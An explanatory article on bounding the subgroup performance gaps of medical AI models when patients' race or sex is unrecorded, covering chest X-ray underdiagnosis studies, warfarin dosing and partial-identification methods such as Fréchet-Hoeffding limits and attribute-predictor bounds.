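# Certifying the fairness of medical AI when patients' protected attributes are unknown

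## Why a diagnostic model's fairness gap may be impossible to measure, and what a certificate promises

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses patient data, such as a chest X-ray, to estimate whether the patient has a disease. Its accuracy can differ between groups. For instance, it may miss pneumonia more often in women than in men. Researchers call this difference a subgroup performance gap. The characteristic that separates the groups, such as race, sex, age or disability, is called a protected attribute if law or ethics forbids unjustified differences in treatment based on it. Measuring the gap requires knowing what the model predicted for each patient, whether the patient was really ill, and which group the patient belongs to. Hospitals and developers often don't know the group. A fairness certificate is meant for that situation. It gives a proved upper limit on the gap,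 along with the data and assumptions behind the proof, and can hold even when nobody can measure the gap directly.

In 2018 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a public contest to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with over 1,400 teams in the training phase by its own count. The organisers took unusual care over the labels. Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions spent about six months marking up 30,000 images from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*). Three of them read each test image, and a further specialist settled disputed cases.

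The data for this contest included patients' age and sex but not their race. Shih and colleagues wrote age and sex into the image files, and *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* (Nakao, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2021) breaks the images down by both (16,880 from male patients, 12,804 from female patients). *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) is therefore mistaken about age and sex when it cites the contest as one where nobody could check a model for unfairness because the data came without age, sex or race. But because the NIH collection does not include race, no entrant could work out from the contest data whether a model missed more pneumonia in Black patients than in white ones.

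### Measuring a gap when the groups are known

The invented counts below show what an entrant with full records would calculate.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 160 | 65 | 225 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. It is 80% in group A and 65% in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. The miss rate is the remainder, 20% in group A and 35% in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags, here 10% in both groups. Equalized odds requires TPR and FPR each to be equal across groups, so this model fails because its TPRs differ, even though its FPRs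 are equal.

Calibration is a different requirement, that predicted risks should match observed frequencies. Suppose the model gives every flagged patient a 57% risk of disease. That is correct for the two groups combined, since 225 of the 395 flagged patients are ill. But 67% of flagged patients in group A are ill and 42% in group B, so 57% is too low for group A and too high for group B. Equalized odds would not fix this. If the model caught 80% of cases in group B as well, still only 47% of its flagged patients there would be ill. Whenever a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model cannot equalize both error rates and also the share of flagged patients who are ill, so someone has to choose which measure matters.

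### The gaps found in chest X-ray models

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network separately on each of three public collections (MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and the NIH's ChestX-ray14) and on all three combined (707,626 images). They then examined one output, "no finding", which marks an image as free of disease. A false positive on that label means the model has declared a sick patient healthy, and they call the rate of these errors the underdiagnosis rate.

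On MIMIC-CXR the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, and Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The model also wrongly marked fewer healthy patients in these groups as ill, so it was biased towards "healthy" for them rather than simply less accurate. On the NIH images the rate was instead higher for men and for patients over 80, though the over-80 test group had only 37 images labelled "no finding".

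The same team measured gaps of this kind in an earlier paper, *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020). For each of 14 labels, they took the difference in TPR between the best-served and worst-served groups. Averaged over the labels, that difference on MIMIC-CXR was 7.2 percentage points by sex, 10.0 by insurance type, 22.6 by race and 24.5 by age. For pneumonia, the difference by race reached 44 points. The race figures need some caution because they compare the extremes of six groups, the smallest of which supplied 0.29% of the images, and chance alone will widen the difference between those extremes.

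Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the 2021 study's design cannot show whether these numbers reveal a fault in the model. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7–9% of women over 40 and 14–21% of women under 40, depending on race. With base rates that far apart, a single decision threshold will produce unequal error rates whether or not the model is at fault. Their more damaging objection concerns the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, the test labels would contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A model that had learned the doctors' bias would then agree with the test labels and look fair, while a model that read the images correctly would look unfair. This objection applies equally to certificates, because a proof about recorded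 diagnoses holds for patients' actual conditions only to the extent that the diagnoses are correct.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, on 666 CheXpert images with reference diagnoses from radiologists. Three board-certified radiologists read the same images. The model was about as accurate as they were, or more accurate, on three conditions, yet its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were much wider than theirs. Some groups contain few sick patients, so the sizes of these gaps are rough estimates, but the comparison with human readers does not depend on labels that software extracted from reports.

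Other recent studies mostly agree that gaps exist and disagree about their size and direction:

- *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports CheXpert gaps of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race in AUPRC, a summary of how well a model picks out the sick across all thresholds. Radiologists' disagreement was about as frequent in every group, which its authors take as a sign that label noise is a minor cause. Doctors who share a bias would also agree with one another, however.
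- *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men than for women on three collections. One is the NIH collection, where the 2021 study had found men worse off, so the direction of the gap there seems to depend on the model and the measure.
- Glocker and colleagues, whose figures appear in the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, set the overall FPR at 20% and compared TPR minus FPR across groups. Against the average across groups, it was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 6.8–7.8% lower for women on "no finding".

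### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

Withholding a patient's race or sex from a model does not reliably prevent fairness gaps. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, call this approach fairness under unawareness. The networks in the 2021 study already satisfied it, since they received only images, but the gaps still appeared.

One reason is that medical images contain more information about a patient than radiologists can see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to recognise patients' self-identified race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, for most types of scan the networks could tell which of two images came from a Black patient more than 90% of the time, with results ranging from 80% to 99%. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero's internal representation also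 revealed race, though less accurately, even though the model was not trained to identify it. A simple classifier attached to that representation identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did barely better than guessing. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.)

A network that can recover a patient's race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis, but *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) shows how the ability could still do harm. Its experiment took several sets of training images and relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Where a network could not easily tell the groups apart (an AUC below 0.9), the false labels did no statistically significant damage, because the network learned the right pattern from the other group and applied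 it to everyone. The more easily it could tell the groups apart, the more its performance fell for the mislabelled group, because it had in effect learned a separate, wrong rule for those patients.

Leaving race out can also directly reduce a model's accuracy. For *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients of a Californian health system after surgery. Within three years the cancer had returned in 9.5% of white patients and 13.8% of Black patients. The researchers built one model without race and another with it, and flagged patients whose predicted risk passed 5%.

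Without race, the model's predictions for Black patients were too close together, so they were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions spread as widely as real risks do, was 1.51 for these patients, and including race brought it to 1.09. The model without race missed 3.1% of recurrences in white patients and 12.0% in Hispanic patients. Including race changed these rates to 7.9% and 9.2%, narrowing the difference in good part because the model missed more recurrences in white patients. The widest gap in miss rates between any two groups fell only from 8.9 to 7.6 points, well within the statistical uncertainty, while the widest gap in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points. Khor and colleagues regard a missed recurrence as far worse than an unnecessary test. On that view the model with race is fairer, though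 a patient who dreads needless follow-up could reasonably disagree.

### Why the attribute is missing, and where

Privacy law is a common reason that patients' protected attributes are missing. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and Bharti and colleagues cite the US health privacy law HIPAA, which often leads data holders to remove such fields before sharing data. Patients may also decline to answer because they fear discrimination or see no point in the question, and some developers never thought the attribute worth recording. Limited money and staff time restrict the collection of both attributes and diagnoses. The RSNA contest, for example, relied on volunteers, who completed three readings for only 4,527 of its 30,000 images.

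Existing records can be incomplete or second-hand. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR collected race and insurance type only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack both. Khor and colleagues' health system pieced race together from membership and utilization data, preferred language and birth certificates. The data that hospitals do record may also never be published. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products on the market. Only 77 reported performance by sex, age or race along with the number of patients in each group, and only 8 did so for race. The review found no evidence that newer studies do better.

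The claims anyone can prove about a model's fairness depend on which data lack the protected attribute. The RSNA contest data include diagnoses but not race, while other collections, such as MIMIC-CXR, pair chest X-rays with race. A developer can use such a collection to train an attribute predictor, a model that guesses race from the image, and run it on the contest images. The patients it assigns to each race form a proxy group, which will overlap imperfectly with the true group. Even unlimited data of both kinds would not in general determine the true fairness gap, which statisticians would therefore call not identifiable.

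A developer may instead have the attribute during development but not at the hospital that uses the model. The developer can then measure the gap on the development data, but it may not carry over to new patients. A difference between the patients a model was tested on and those doctors use it on is called distribution shift. MIMIC-CXR contains a small version of this problem within a single hospital, since a gap by race measured on patients who went to intensive care may not hold for those who came only to the emergency department.

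For some attributes, there is no data on which to train a predictor. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observe that gender presentation, as distinct from sex, plays a large part in social bias and that hospitals do not routinely record it. The remaining options are to limit the harm to any group above a certain size, whoever its members are, or to ask a small sample of patients about the attribute directly.

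### Estimates, confidence intervals and worst-case bounds

With full records, the estimated TPR gap in the table above is 15 points. A different sample of 300 sick patients would have given a somewhat different figure, and the 95% confidence interval, from about 4 to 26 points, expresses that uncertainty. Narrowing the interval takes many more patients. For tuberculosis detection, Walston and colleagues calculate that estimating a TPR of 90% to within 5 points takes 139 infected patients of each sex, or about 2,800 people if one in ten has the disease. By their calculation, 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets may be too small.

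Without group labels, the hospital has only the right-hand column. It knows from elsewhere that group B accounts for 100 of the 300 sick patients, but not which ones. The model missed 75 people. If all of them belonged to group B, the TPR would be 25% for group B and 100% for group A, a gap of 75 points. If all of them belonged to group A, the TPR would be 62.5% for group A and 100% for group B, a gap of 37.5 points in the other direction. Every split in between fits the records equally well. This range of gaps is the partial identification set, and the largest gap, 75 points, is the worst-case bound. Ten times as many patients, in the same proportions, would cut the width of the confidence interval to about a third but would not change the worst-case bound.

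Walston and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a real product, Lunit Insight CXR, whose TPR averaged 84% over 27 studies. Women made up 47% of the patients. If they also made up 47% of the sick, their TPR could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, with the same average. By the same formula, a group that makes up 14% of patients, the typical share of Asian patients in studies that reported race, could have a TPR of zero. Such a bound is vacuous because it rules nothing out. An attribute predictor can tighten it, because accurate guesses about group membership exclude most of the extreme ways the errors could be split between groups. Bharti and colleagues show how to compute the remaining worst case from the predictor's error rates and the model's performance on the proxy groups.

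Those inputs also come from finite samples, so a usable certificate combines both kinds of uncertainty in a worst-case bound with a confidence level. For example, a hypothetical certificate might state with 95% confidence that, among adults who had a frontal chest X-ray at two named hospitals in 2026, the model's TPR for radiologist-confirmed pneumonia at a threshold of 0.4 differs between women and men by at most 8 percentage points. This guarantee would depend on the sex predictor erring no more often on these patients than it did in testing.

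Leaving out any part of that sentence could mislead a reader. The metric is needed because a model can improve on one measure and worsen on another, as the colorectal models did. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, recommends that fairness reports also include the threshold policy, the number of cases in each group and the uncertainty. The groups must be named because a limit on the gap between women and men does not limit the gap between Hispanic and white women. The hospitals and dates define the only population the proof covers, and "radiologist-confirmed" specifies whose diagnoses count as the truth. The 95% means that a method of this kind, used repeatedly on fresh samples, would give a limit below the true gap at most one time in twenty, if its assumptions hold.

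The assumptions deserve the closest reading because only some of them can be checked. Bharti and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the errors of the diagnostic model and the attribute predictor are independent given a patient's true group and diagnosis. Testing that assumption requires records of both group and diagnosis for the same patients, and those records are missing. Their own bound requires the attribute predictor to be accurate enough relative to the diagnostic model, which a developer can verify from quantities already in hand.

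## Warfarin dosing: what two separate datasets can reveal

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. Newer drugs exist, but according to the review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, warfarin remains the best choice for patients with mechanical heart valves or severe kidney disease, and in many low-income countries. The right dose varies roughly ten-fold between patients. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* explains that too little can leave a patient with a clot and too much can cause major bleeding, so doctors start with an estimate and adjust it after repeated blood tests. Many researchers have built models to predict the final dose, but these may work better for some ethnic groups than for others.

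Suppose a hospital wants to check its dosing model for a gap by race but has no record of its patients' race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, worked out what the hospital could learn from a second dataset. The hospital's own dataset contains the model's decision for each patient, the true outcome (here, the dose the patient turned out to need) and proxy variables that correlate with race, such as genes or home address. The second dataset, often a census, contains race and the same proxy variables, but no decisions or outcomes. The datasets share no identifier, so the hospital can't match its patients to people in the second dataset.

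### Why more data does not settle the question

The problem arises even with two groups and one yes-or-no decision. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. The hospital knows that 300 of them belong to group b and 700 to group a, and that its model detected the disease in 800 of the 1,000. It does not know x, the number of detected patients in group b.

| | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
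| Detected | 800 − x | x | 800 |
| Missed | x − 100 | 300 − x | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Given the totals and x, we could work out the other three cells by subtraction. But neither dataset contains x, and we still could not find it with a larger sample, as in the previous section's example.

Kallus and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If some patients share the same proxy values but differ in both race and outcome, then at least two complete descriptions of the population fit both datasets perfectly and imply different gaps. The proof covers gaps in the TPR, in the share of healthy patients the model leaves unflagged, and in the share of all patients it flags. It also covers gaps in the share of flagged patients who are ill, since that only swaps the roles of decision and outcome. None of these gaps is identifiable, so Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate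 "spurious" unless a further assumption supports it.

### How far the gap can range

The table rules out some gaps because no cell can be negative. If x were below 100, the number of missed patients in group a would be negative, and x cannot exceed 300, the number of patients in group b. Group b's TPR therefore lies between 33% (100/300) and 100%. If it is 33%, the model detects all 700 patients in group a, and the gap (a minus b) is +67 percentage points. If it is 100%, the model detects 500 of the 700 patients in group a, or 71%, and the gap is −29 points.

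This reasoning is an instance of the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits, a classical result about how far two properties can overlap:

max(0, P(b) + P(detected) − 1) ≤ P(b and detected) ≤ min(P(b), P(detected))

Here P(b) is 0.3 and P(detected) is 0.8. They add up to 1.1, so at least 10% of the patients must have both properties, and at most 30% can. Every value in between is possible, and no method can narrow this range, called the partial identification set, without more data or another assumption.

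Proxy variables are one source of such data. Suppose a genetic variant is common in group b and rare in group a, and the hospital knows who carries it.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 700 |
| Of these, in group b | 270 | 30 |
| Of these, detected | 200 | 600 |
| Possible number both in group b and detected | 170 to 200 | 0 to 30 |

The limits now apply within each column. Adding the columns gives between 170 and 230 detected patients in group b, so the group's TPR lies between 57% and 77%, and the gap lies between +5 and +33 points. The interval has shrunk from 95 points wide to 29 and no longer includes zero, so the hospital can conclude, without knowing any patient's group, that the model does worse for group b.

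The interval's width and position depend on different things. If the model had detected 80% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers, the interval would still be 29 points wide, but it would run from −14 to +14. An auditor who used carriers as a stand-in for group b would see equal detection rates and might declare the model fair, although the true gap could be as large as 14 points in either direction. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for demographic parity, the requirement that positive decisions be equally common in every group. Even if a developer assigns each person to their most probable group, parity between the assigned groups does not guarantee parity between the true ones.

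The example is easier than the problem Kallus and colleagues solve, because it supposes that the hospital knows how many of the sick patients belong to each group. A census has no diagnoses. It gives each group's share of all people with certain proxy values, sick and healthy together, so the number of sick patients in each group is uncertain too. To find group b's highest possible TPR, their formula places as many of its members as the limits allow among the detected cases and as few as possible among the missed ones:

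highest TPR = (most detected cases in b) / (most detected cases in b + fewest missed cases in b)

The lowest TPR comes from the opposite arrangement.

For an uncommon disease, these bounds can easily be uninformative. The invented hospital in the previous section had 2,000 patients, half in each group, and its model caught 225 cases and missed 75. From these facts alone, an auditor cannot rule out that all the detected cases were in one group and all the missed cases in the other, which would be a 100-point gap in detection rates. A proxy helps only if it identifies some patients' group with near certainty. If missed cases make up 4% of the patients with a given proxy value, all of those cases could be outside group b unless group b makes up more than 96% of those patients. The two-dataset method therefore suits common outcomes, such as needing a high dose of warfarin, much better than it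 suits screening for rare disease.

### When the data do give a single answer

The first of two exceptions to the impossibility result is a perfect proxy. If everyone with the same proxy values belongs to the same group, the hospital in effect knows the group. A proxy is equally good if everyone with the same proxy values has the same decision and outcome, because the second dataset then shows how those values are distributed in each group. A proxy can also meet the requirement in one way for some patients and in the other way for the rest. Real proxies are rarely this good, but the exception explains why strong ones give narrow intervals.

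The second exception is the assumption that race is unrelated to decisions or outcomes among patients who share the same proxy values. In the example, group b would then match group a's detection rates of 67% among carriers and 86% among non-carriers. Group b's overall TPR would be 69% and group a's 85%, a gap of 16 points.

Kallus and colleagues doubt that the assumption often holds, because the proxies shared by both datasets tend to be few and crude. There is direct evidence against it for warfarin. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* groups patients in a large international cohort by their genetic sensitivity to the drug. Among patients with normal sensitivity, the median stable dose was 40 mg a week for Black patients, 36 for white patients and 28 for Asian patients. Each category combines several genotypes, which may account for part of the difference. But according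 to *Cardiovascular precision medicine*, the standard dosing algorithms also leave out several variants that matter in patients of African ancestry. Race can therefore remain linked to the required dose even among patients whose recorded genes are identical.

The same weakness appears in insurance. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums and compared the self-reports with race inferred from names and addresses. The errors in inferred race varied with the neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth, and they remained correlated with the part of the premium that the other variables did not explain. Simple misclassification tends to shrink the measured gap between groups because it mixes them together, but errors with these patterns can also enlarge it, so an auditor cannot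 assume that the estimate understates the true gap.

*Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026) also obtains a single answer, but from different assumptions. It assumes that the analyst has a calibrated score for group membership, that the score carries no further information about the average outcome once the group and any control variables are known, and that the effect of membership is the same for everyone. With no control variables, the gap then equals the covariance of the score and the outcome divided by the variance of the score. The method fails exactly when the control variables determine the score, because the score then has no remaining variation from which to estimate the gap.

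Applied to the carriers and non-carriers above, these approaches give four different answers:

| Approach | Gap in TPR (a minus b) |
|---|---|
| Fréchet-Hoeffding limits, no further assumption | 5 to 33 points |
| Treat every carrier as group b and everyone else as group a | 19 points |
| Assume that group is unrelated to detection, given carrier status | 16 points |
| Assume that carrier status is unrelated to detection, given group | 22 points |

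The counts are the same in every row, so the differences between the single figures come entirely from the assumptions. Kurbucz also bounds the error from a miscalibrated score. If the score were off by up to 5 percentage points, the 22-point estimate could be off by about 4 points. That bound does not cover a failure of the other assumption. Genes would violate that assumption, because a variant that changes how the body handles warfarin helps predict the dose even when the patient's race is known.

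### What the warfarin data reveal

For their medical example, Kallus and colleagues took a public dataset of 5,700 patients on warfarin and kept the 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose final dose was on record. They called a dose above 35 mg a week high. A linear regression predicted each patient's dose from the other recorded variables, apparently including ethnicity, and recommended a high dose if the prediction exceeded that threshold. TPR here means the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one; the others would start on too low a dose.

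The researchers then simulated a hospital without race data. They split the patients at random, hid race in one half, and hid doses and recommendations in the other. They tried three sets of proxies: variants of two genes (CYP2C9 and VKORC1), the patient's current medications, and both together.

The genes are an unusually good proxy because they predict both race and dose. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reports that one VKORC1 variant occurs in 90% of Asians, 37% of Europeans and 14% of Africans. It also reports that the two genes explain 40–50% of the variation in dose. In the cohort of *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity*, 95.1% of Black patients responded normally to the drug, while 74.8% of Asian patients were genetically sensitive to it.

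With the genetic proxies, the whole interval for the gap between Asian patients and everyone else lay below zero. This means the model was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one, whatever the hidden overlap between race and outcome. For Black patients against the rest, neither genes nor medications alone could establish the direction of the gap, but combining them showed a gap in Black patients' favour at the 95% confidence level. The combination also narrowed the interval for white patients against the rest, but Kallus and colleagues report no definite direction for it.

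Pairwise comparisons gave similar results. White patients had a higher TPR than Asian patients, and using medications as well as genes as proxies showed that the difference was substantial. None of the proxies established the direction or size of the difference between white and Black patients. This is consistent with the result for Black patients against the rest, because "the rest" includes Asian patients, whose TPR was low. The white-Asian comparison was probably clearer because the genes separate Asian patients from the others much better than they separate Black patients from white ones, since a patient without the VKORC1 variant could easily be Black or white.

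The finding about Asian patients concerns a small part of that group. In *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach*, which uses the same international cohort, three-quarters of Asian patients needed no more than 28 mg a week, compared with 42.5 mg for white patients and 52.5 mg for Black patients. Fewer than a quarter of Asian patients can therefore have needed more than 35 mg. A model can do well for most Asian patients and still miss the few who need a high dose. A bound on the TPR gap also does not protect against the opposite error, giving a high dose to someone who needs a low one, which is the error that causes bleeding. A hospital would need a separate bound on the FPR gap to cover that error.

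All these intervals must also account for sampling error, because the hospital has to estimate from finite samples how race, decisions and outcomes depend on the proxies. Kallus and colleagues fit one model for race and another for decisions and outcomes, then add correction terms so that small errors in the models have a negligible effect on the ends of the interval. They then extend both ends by a margin for sampling error. In large samples, the extended interval contains the entire partial identification set at least 95% of the time. The figure on a fairness certificate would be whichever end of the extended interval is further from zero.

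### Weaker proxies and the smoothness assumption

The warfarin study had good proxies, so Kallus and colleagues tested ordinary ones on US mortgage applications, for which lenders must record race. They used 14,903 applications from 2011–2012 as the dataset without race, and all the applications from the same population as the second dataset. Their proxies were the applicant's county, income, or both. The records lacked information on who later defaulted, so they could compare only approval rates.

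Every interval contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. The samples were large enough that chance added little to the width, so collecting more applications would hardly have helped. County was more informative about race than income was, and adding income to county made almost no difference. All the proxies were equally poor at predicting approval. Neither a lender nor a regulator could use such an interval to show whether the lender treats groups equally.

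Kallus and colleagues then tried to narrow the intervals with a smoothness assumption. The Fréchet-Hoeffding limits treat each proxy value separately, so in the worst case they allow most approved applicants to be Black at an income of $50,000 and almost none at $51,000, provided the totals fit. The smoothness assumption rules out such jumps by limiting how much a group's share of the people with the same decision can change between similar proxy values. The ends of the interval then have no simple formula, but a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

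With income as the only proxy, the assumption narrowed the result: white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same. The size of any gap remained unclear, as did whether white applicants were approved more or less often than applicants of Asian or Pacific Islander origin.

Even this modest gain may be overstated. The researchers had to choose how much change to allow, and they chose the smallest amount that did not contradict the data. If real shares change faster than that, the narrowed interval could exclude the true value. The two datasets can rule out an assumed degree of smoothness but cannot confirm it, so researchers must justify it from knowledge of the subject. For genes, it is not obvious what would make two variants "similar".

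### When the two datasets disagree

So far, both datasets have described the same population. But a hospital's patients usually differ from the people in a census, so even the frequency of each proxy value may differ between the two sources. Two 2025 papers with the same main title address the practical side of combining such sources.

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) filled in the missing overlap by assuming independence. They acknowledged that the problem has no unique solution without an assumption like this. The fairness measures they computed were mostly close to the true ones on three standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit. They left bounds to later work.

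The second *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) supplied the bounds. Its running example is a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupation, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. If each of the three variables has two values, there are eight combinations. The known totals leave two of the eight probabilities free. The researchers tried 100 values for each of the two, kept every pair that gave a valid distribution, and computed the fairness gap for each pair.

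In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of possible gaps always contained the true one, but for approval rates it was 57 points wide on average. The average of all the possible gaps was a better guide than that width suggests, since its errors centred on zero, but they still had a spread of about 15 points. A hospital estimating one gap for one model can't rely on errors cancelling out as they did over thousands of random cases.

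Assuming independence worked less well this time. The researchers measured fairness as a ratio of favourable decisions between two groups, with 1 meaning equality. The estimates were within 0.001 of the true ratio on the reoffending data, but were wrong by 0.05 to 0.16 on the income data and by 0.18 to 0.19 on the credit data. An auditor with only the separated data could not have told which case applied. The bounds were wide but could still be useful. On the income data, every possible ratio between women and men was below 0.8, the level under which US employment regulators may suspect discrimination.

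To handle sources that disagree, the researchers kept the census figures for occupation and ethnicity and took from the bank only the share of customers with high savings within each occupation. The ranges stayed 56 to 57 points wide as the mismatch grew. In a footnote, Kallus and colleagues mention the opposite solution, which keeps the main dataset's mix of proxy values and takes from the second dataset only the share of each race at each value.

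The choice between the two rules matters because they describe different groups of people. In the earlier example, 30% of the hospital's sick patients carried the variant. Suppose only 10% of sick people in the wider population do. The footnote's rule still gives a gap of 5 to 33 points for the hospital's patients. The rule in Ramineni and colleagues' second paper gives a gap of 2 to 46 points for the wider population. A hospital that wants to certify its model for its own patients needs the footnote's rule.

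Neither rule helps if the link between proxy and group is different at the hospital. In the second dataset, 90% of carriers may belong to group b, while only 70% of carriers among this hospital's patients do. With the correct figure, the interval would run from −21 to +45 points, and the hospital could no longer tell which group its model serves worse. It could not discover the mistake from the two datasets, because the only one that records group membership covers other people.

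The method for disagreeing sources is also at an early stage. The simulations used three binary variables and measured only how often each group receives a favourable decision, not the TPR. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible as variables are added, because five can already leave 18 probabilities free. The formulas of Kallus and colleagues avoid that search when there are two groups, and they also cover the TPR.

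## A chest X-ray classifier: bounding the gap between women and men

Genes were a convenient proxy for race in the warfarin study because many patients share the same variants. But almost every chest X-ray is unique, so nobody can count the women among patients with the same image, and Bharti and colleagues consider the two-dataset formulas intractable for such data. Their method replaces each image with a single guess at the patient's sex, then allows for the guess being wrong.

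A designer has X-rays labelled with sex but not diagnosis, and uses them to train an attribute predictor and measure its error rates. A developer has X-rays labelled with diagnosis but not sex. The designer gives the developer the predictor and two error rates, U1 and U0. If group 1 is men and group 0 is women, U1 is the share of all patients who are women misclassified as men, and U0 is the share of all patients who are men misclassified as women. A U1 of 1.5% therefore means 15 in every 1,000 patients, not 15 in every 1,000 women.

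### The worst arrangement of errors

Suppose a developer runs the sex predictor and a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients, 900 of whom have the disease. The patient counts are invented, but the error rates come from the real sex predictor described below.

| | Predicted men | Predicted women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, detected | 320 | 420 |
| Of these, missed | 80 | 80 |
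| TPR | 80% | 84% |
| Patients in the wrong group, sick or healthy | 15 | 8 |

The apparent gap is 4 percentage points in women's favour. The developer knows that about 15 of the predicted men are women and about 8 of the predicted women are men, but not which patients they are, whether they are sick, or whether the model detected their disease.

In the worst case for men, all 15 misplaced women were sick and detected, which inflated the men's TPR. Removing them leaves 305 detected men. All 8 misplaced men were sick and missed, so adding them raises the number of missed men from 80 to 88. The men's TPR is therefore 305/393, or 77.6%. Moving the same patients raises the women's TPR to 435/507, or 85.8%, so the gap is 8.2 points.

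In the opposite arrangement, the X-ray classifier missed all 15 misplaced women and detected all 8 misplaced men. The men's TPR is then 328/393 (83.5%) and the women's is 412/507 (81.3%), a gap of 2.2 points in men's favour. The developer can certify that the gap is at most 8.2 points without knowing any patient's sex, but cannot say which sex the model serves worse.

Theorem 1 of Bharti and colleagues states this calculation in general form. Let r1 and r0 be the shares of all patients who are sick and whom the predictor calls men or women (0.40 and 0.50 here), and let t1 and t0 be the TPRs of these two proxy groups. The extreme values of the gap, men minus women, are then:

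lowest gap = (r1·t1 − U1) / (r1 − U1 + U0) − (r0·t0 + U1) / (r0 + U1 − U0)

highest gap = (r1·t1 + U0) / (r1 − U1 + U0) − (r0·t0 − U0) / (r0 + U1 − U0)

The certified limit is whichever of the two is further from zero. The proof applies the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits from the warfarin section within each proxy group. The same formulas bound the FPR gap when applied to healthy patients instead of sick ones. The bound is tight, meaning some population would produce exactly this gap, although Bharti and colleagues call such populations unlikely.

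### When the formula fails

The worst case for women required 15 missed patients among the predicted men. If there had been only 10, the arrangement would have been impossible and the formula would have been wrong. Assumption 1 rules this out. Within each proxy group, the number of misplaced patients must not exceed the number of detected sick patients or the number of missed ones. In symbols, for each group:

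U1/r1 ≤ t1 ≤ 1 − U1/r1  and  U0/r0 ≤ t0 ≤ 1 − U0/r0

In the example, the TPR must lie between 3.75% and 96.25% for predicted men and between 1.6% and 98.4% for predicted women, and it does for both groups. The developer can check this separately for the TPR and the FPR without knowing anyone's true sex. In another of the paper's experiments, a model predicted which low-income Californians had public health insurance. It had so few false positives that the assumption failed for the FPR, so Bharti and colleagues could bound only the TPR gap.

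A diagnostic model can therefore be too accurate to satisfy Assumption 1. If the model in the example detected 98% of cases in both proxy groups, it would miss only 8 predicted men, fewer than the 15 misplaced women. The developer could still find the worst case by moving patients between groups by hand, without moving more than there are. This would give a limit of 3.7 points. Bharti and colleagues conjecture that a version of their method could work without the assumption, but with more complicated formulas.

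Rare diseases are a more serious problem. Suppose the disease affects 2% of patients, and the predictor and the detection rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 patients, 900 predicted men and 1,100 predicted women are sick. But the predictor misclassifies 1,500 women as men, so all 900 sick patients predicted to be men could be women. Assumption 1 fails, and the formula gives an impossible gap of 753 points.

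Counting by hand does not give a useful bound this time. All 720 detected patients among the predicted men could be women, and all 176 missed patients among the predicted women could be men. The model would then have detected every sick woman and no sick man, a gap of 100 points, which is the largest possible.

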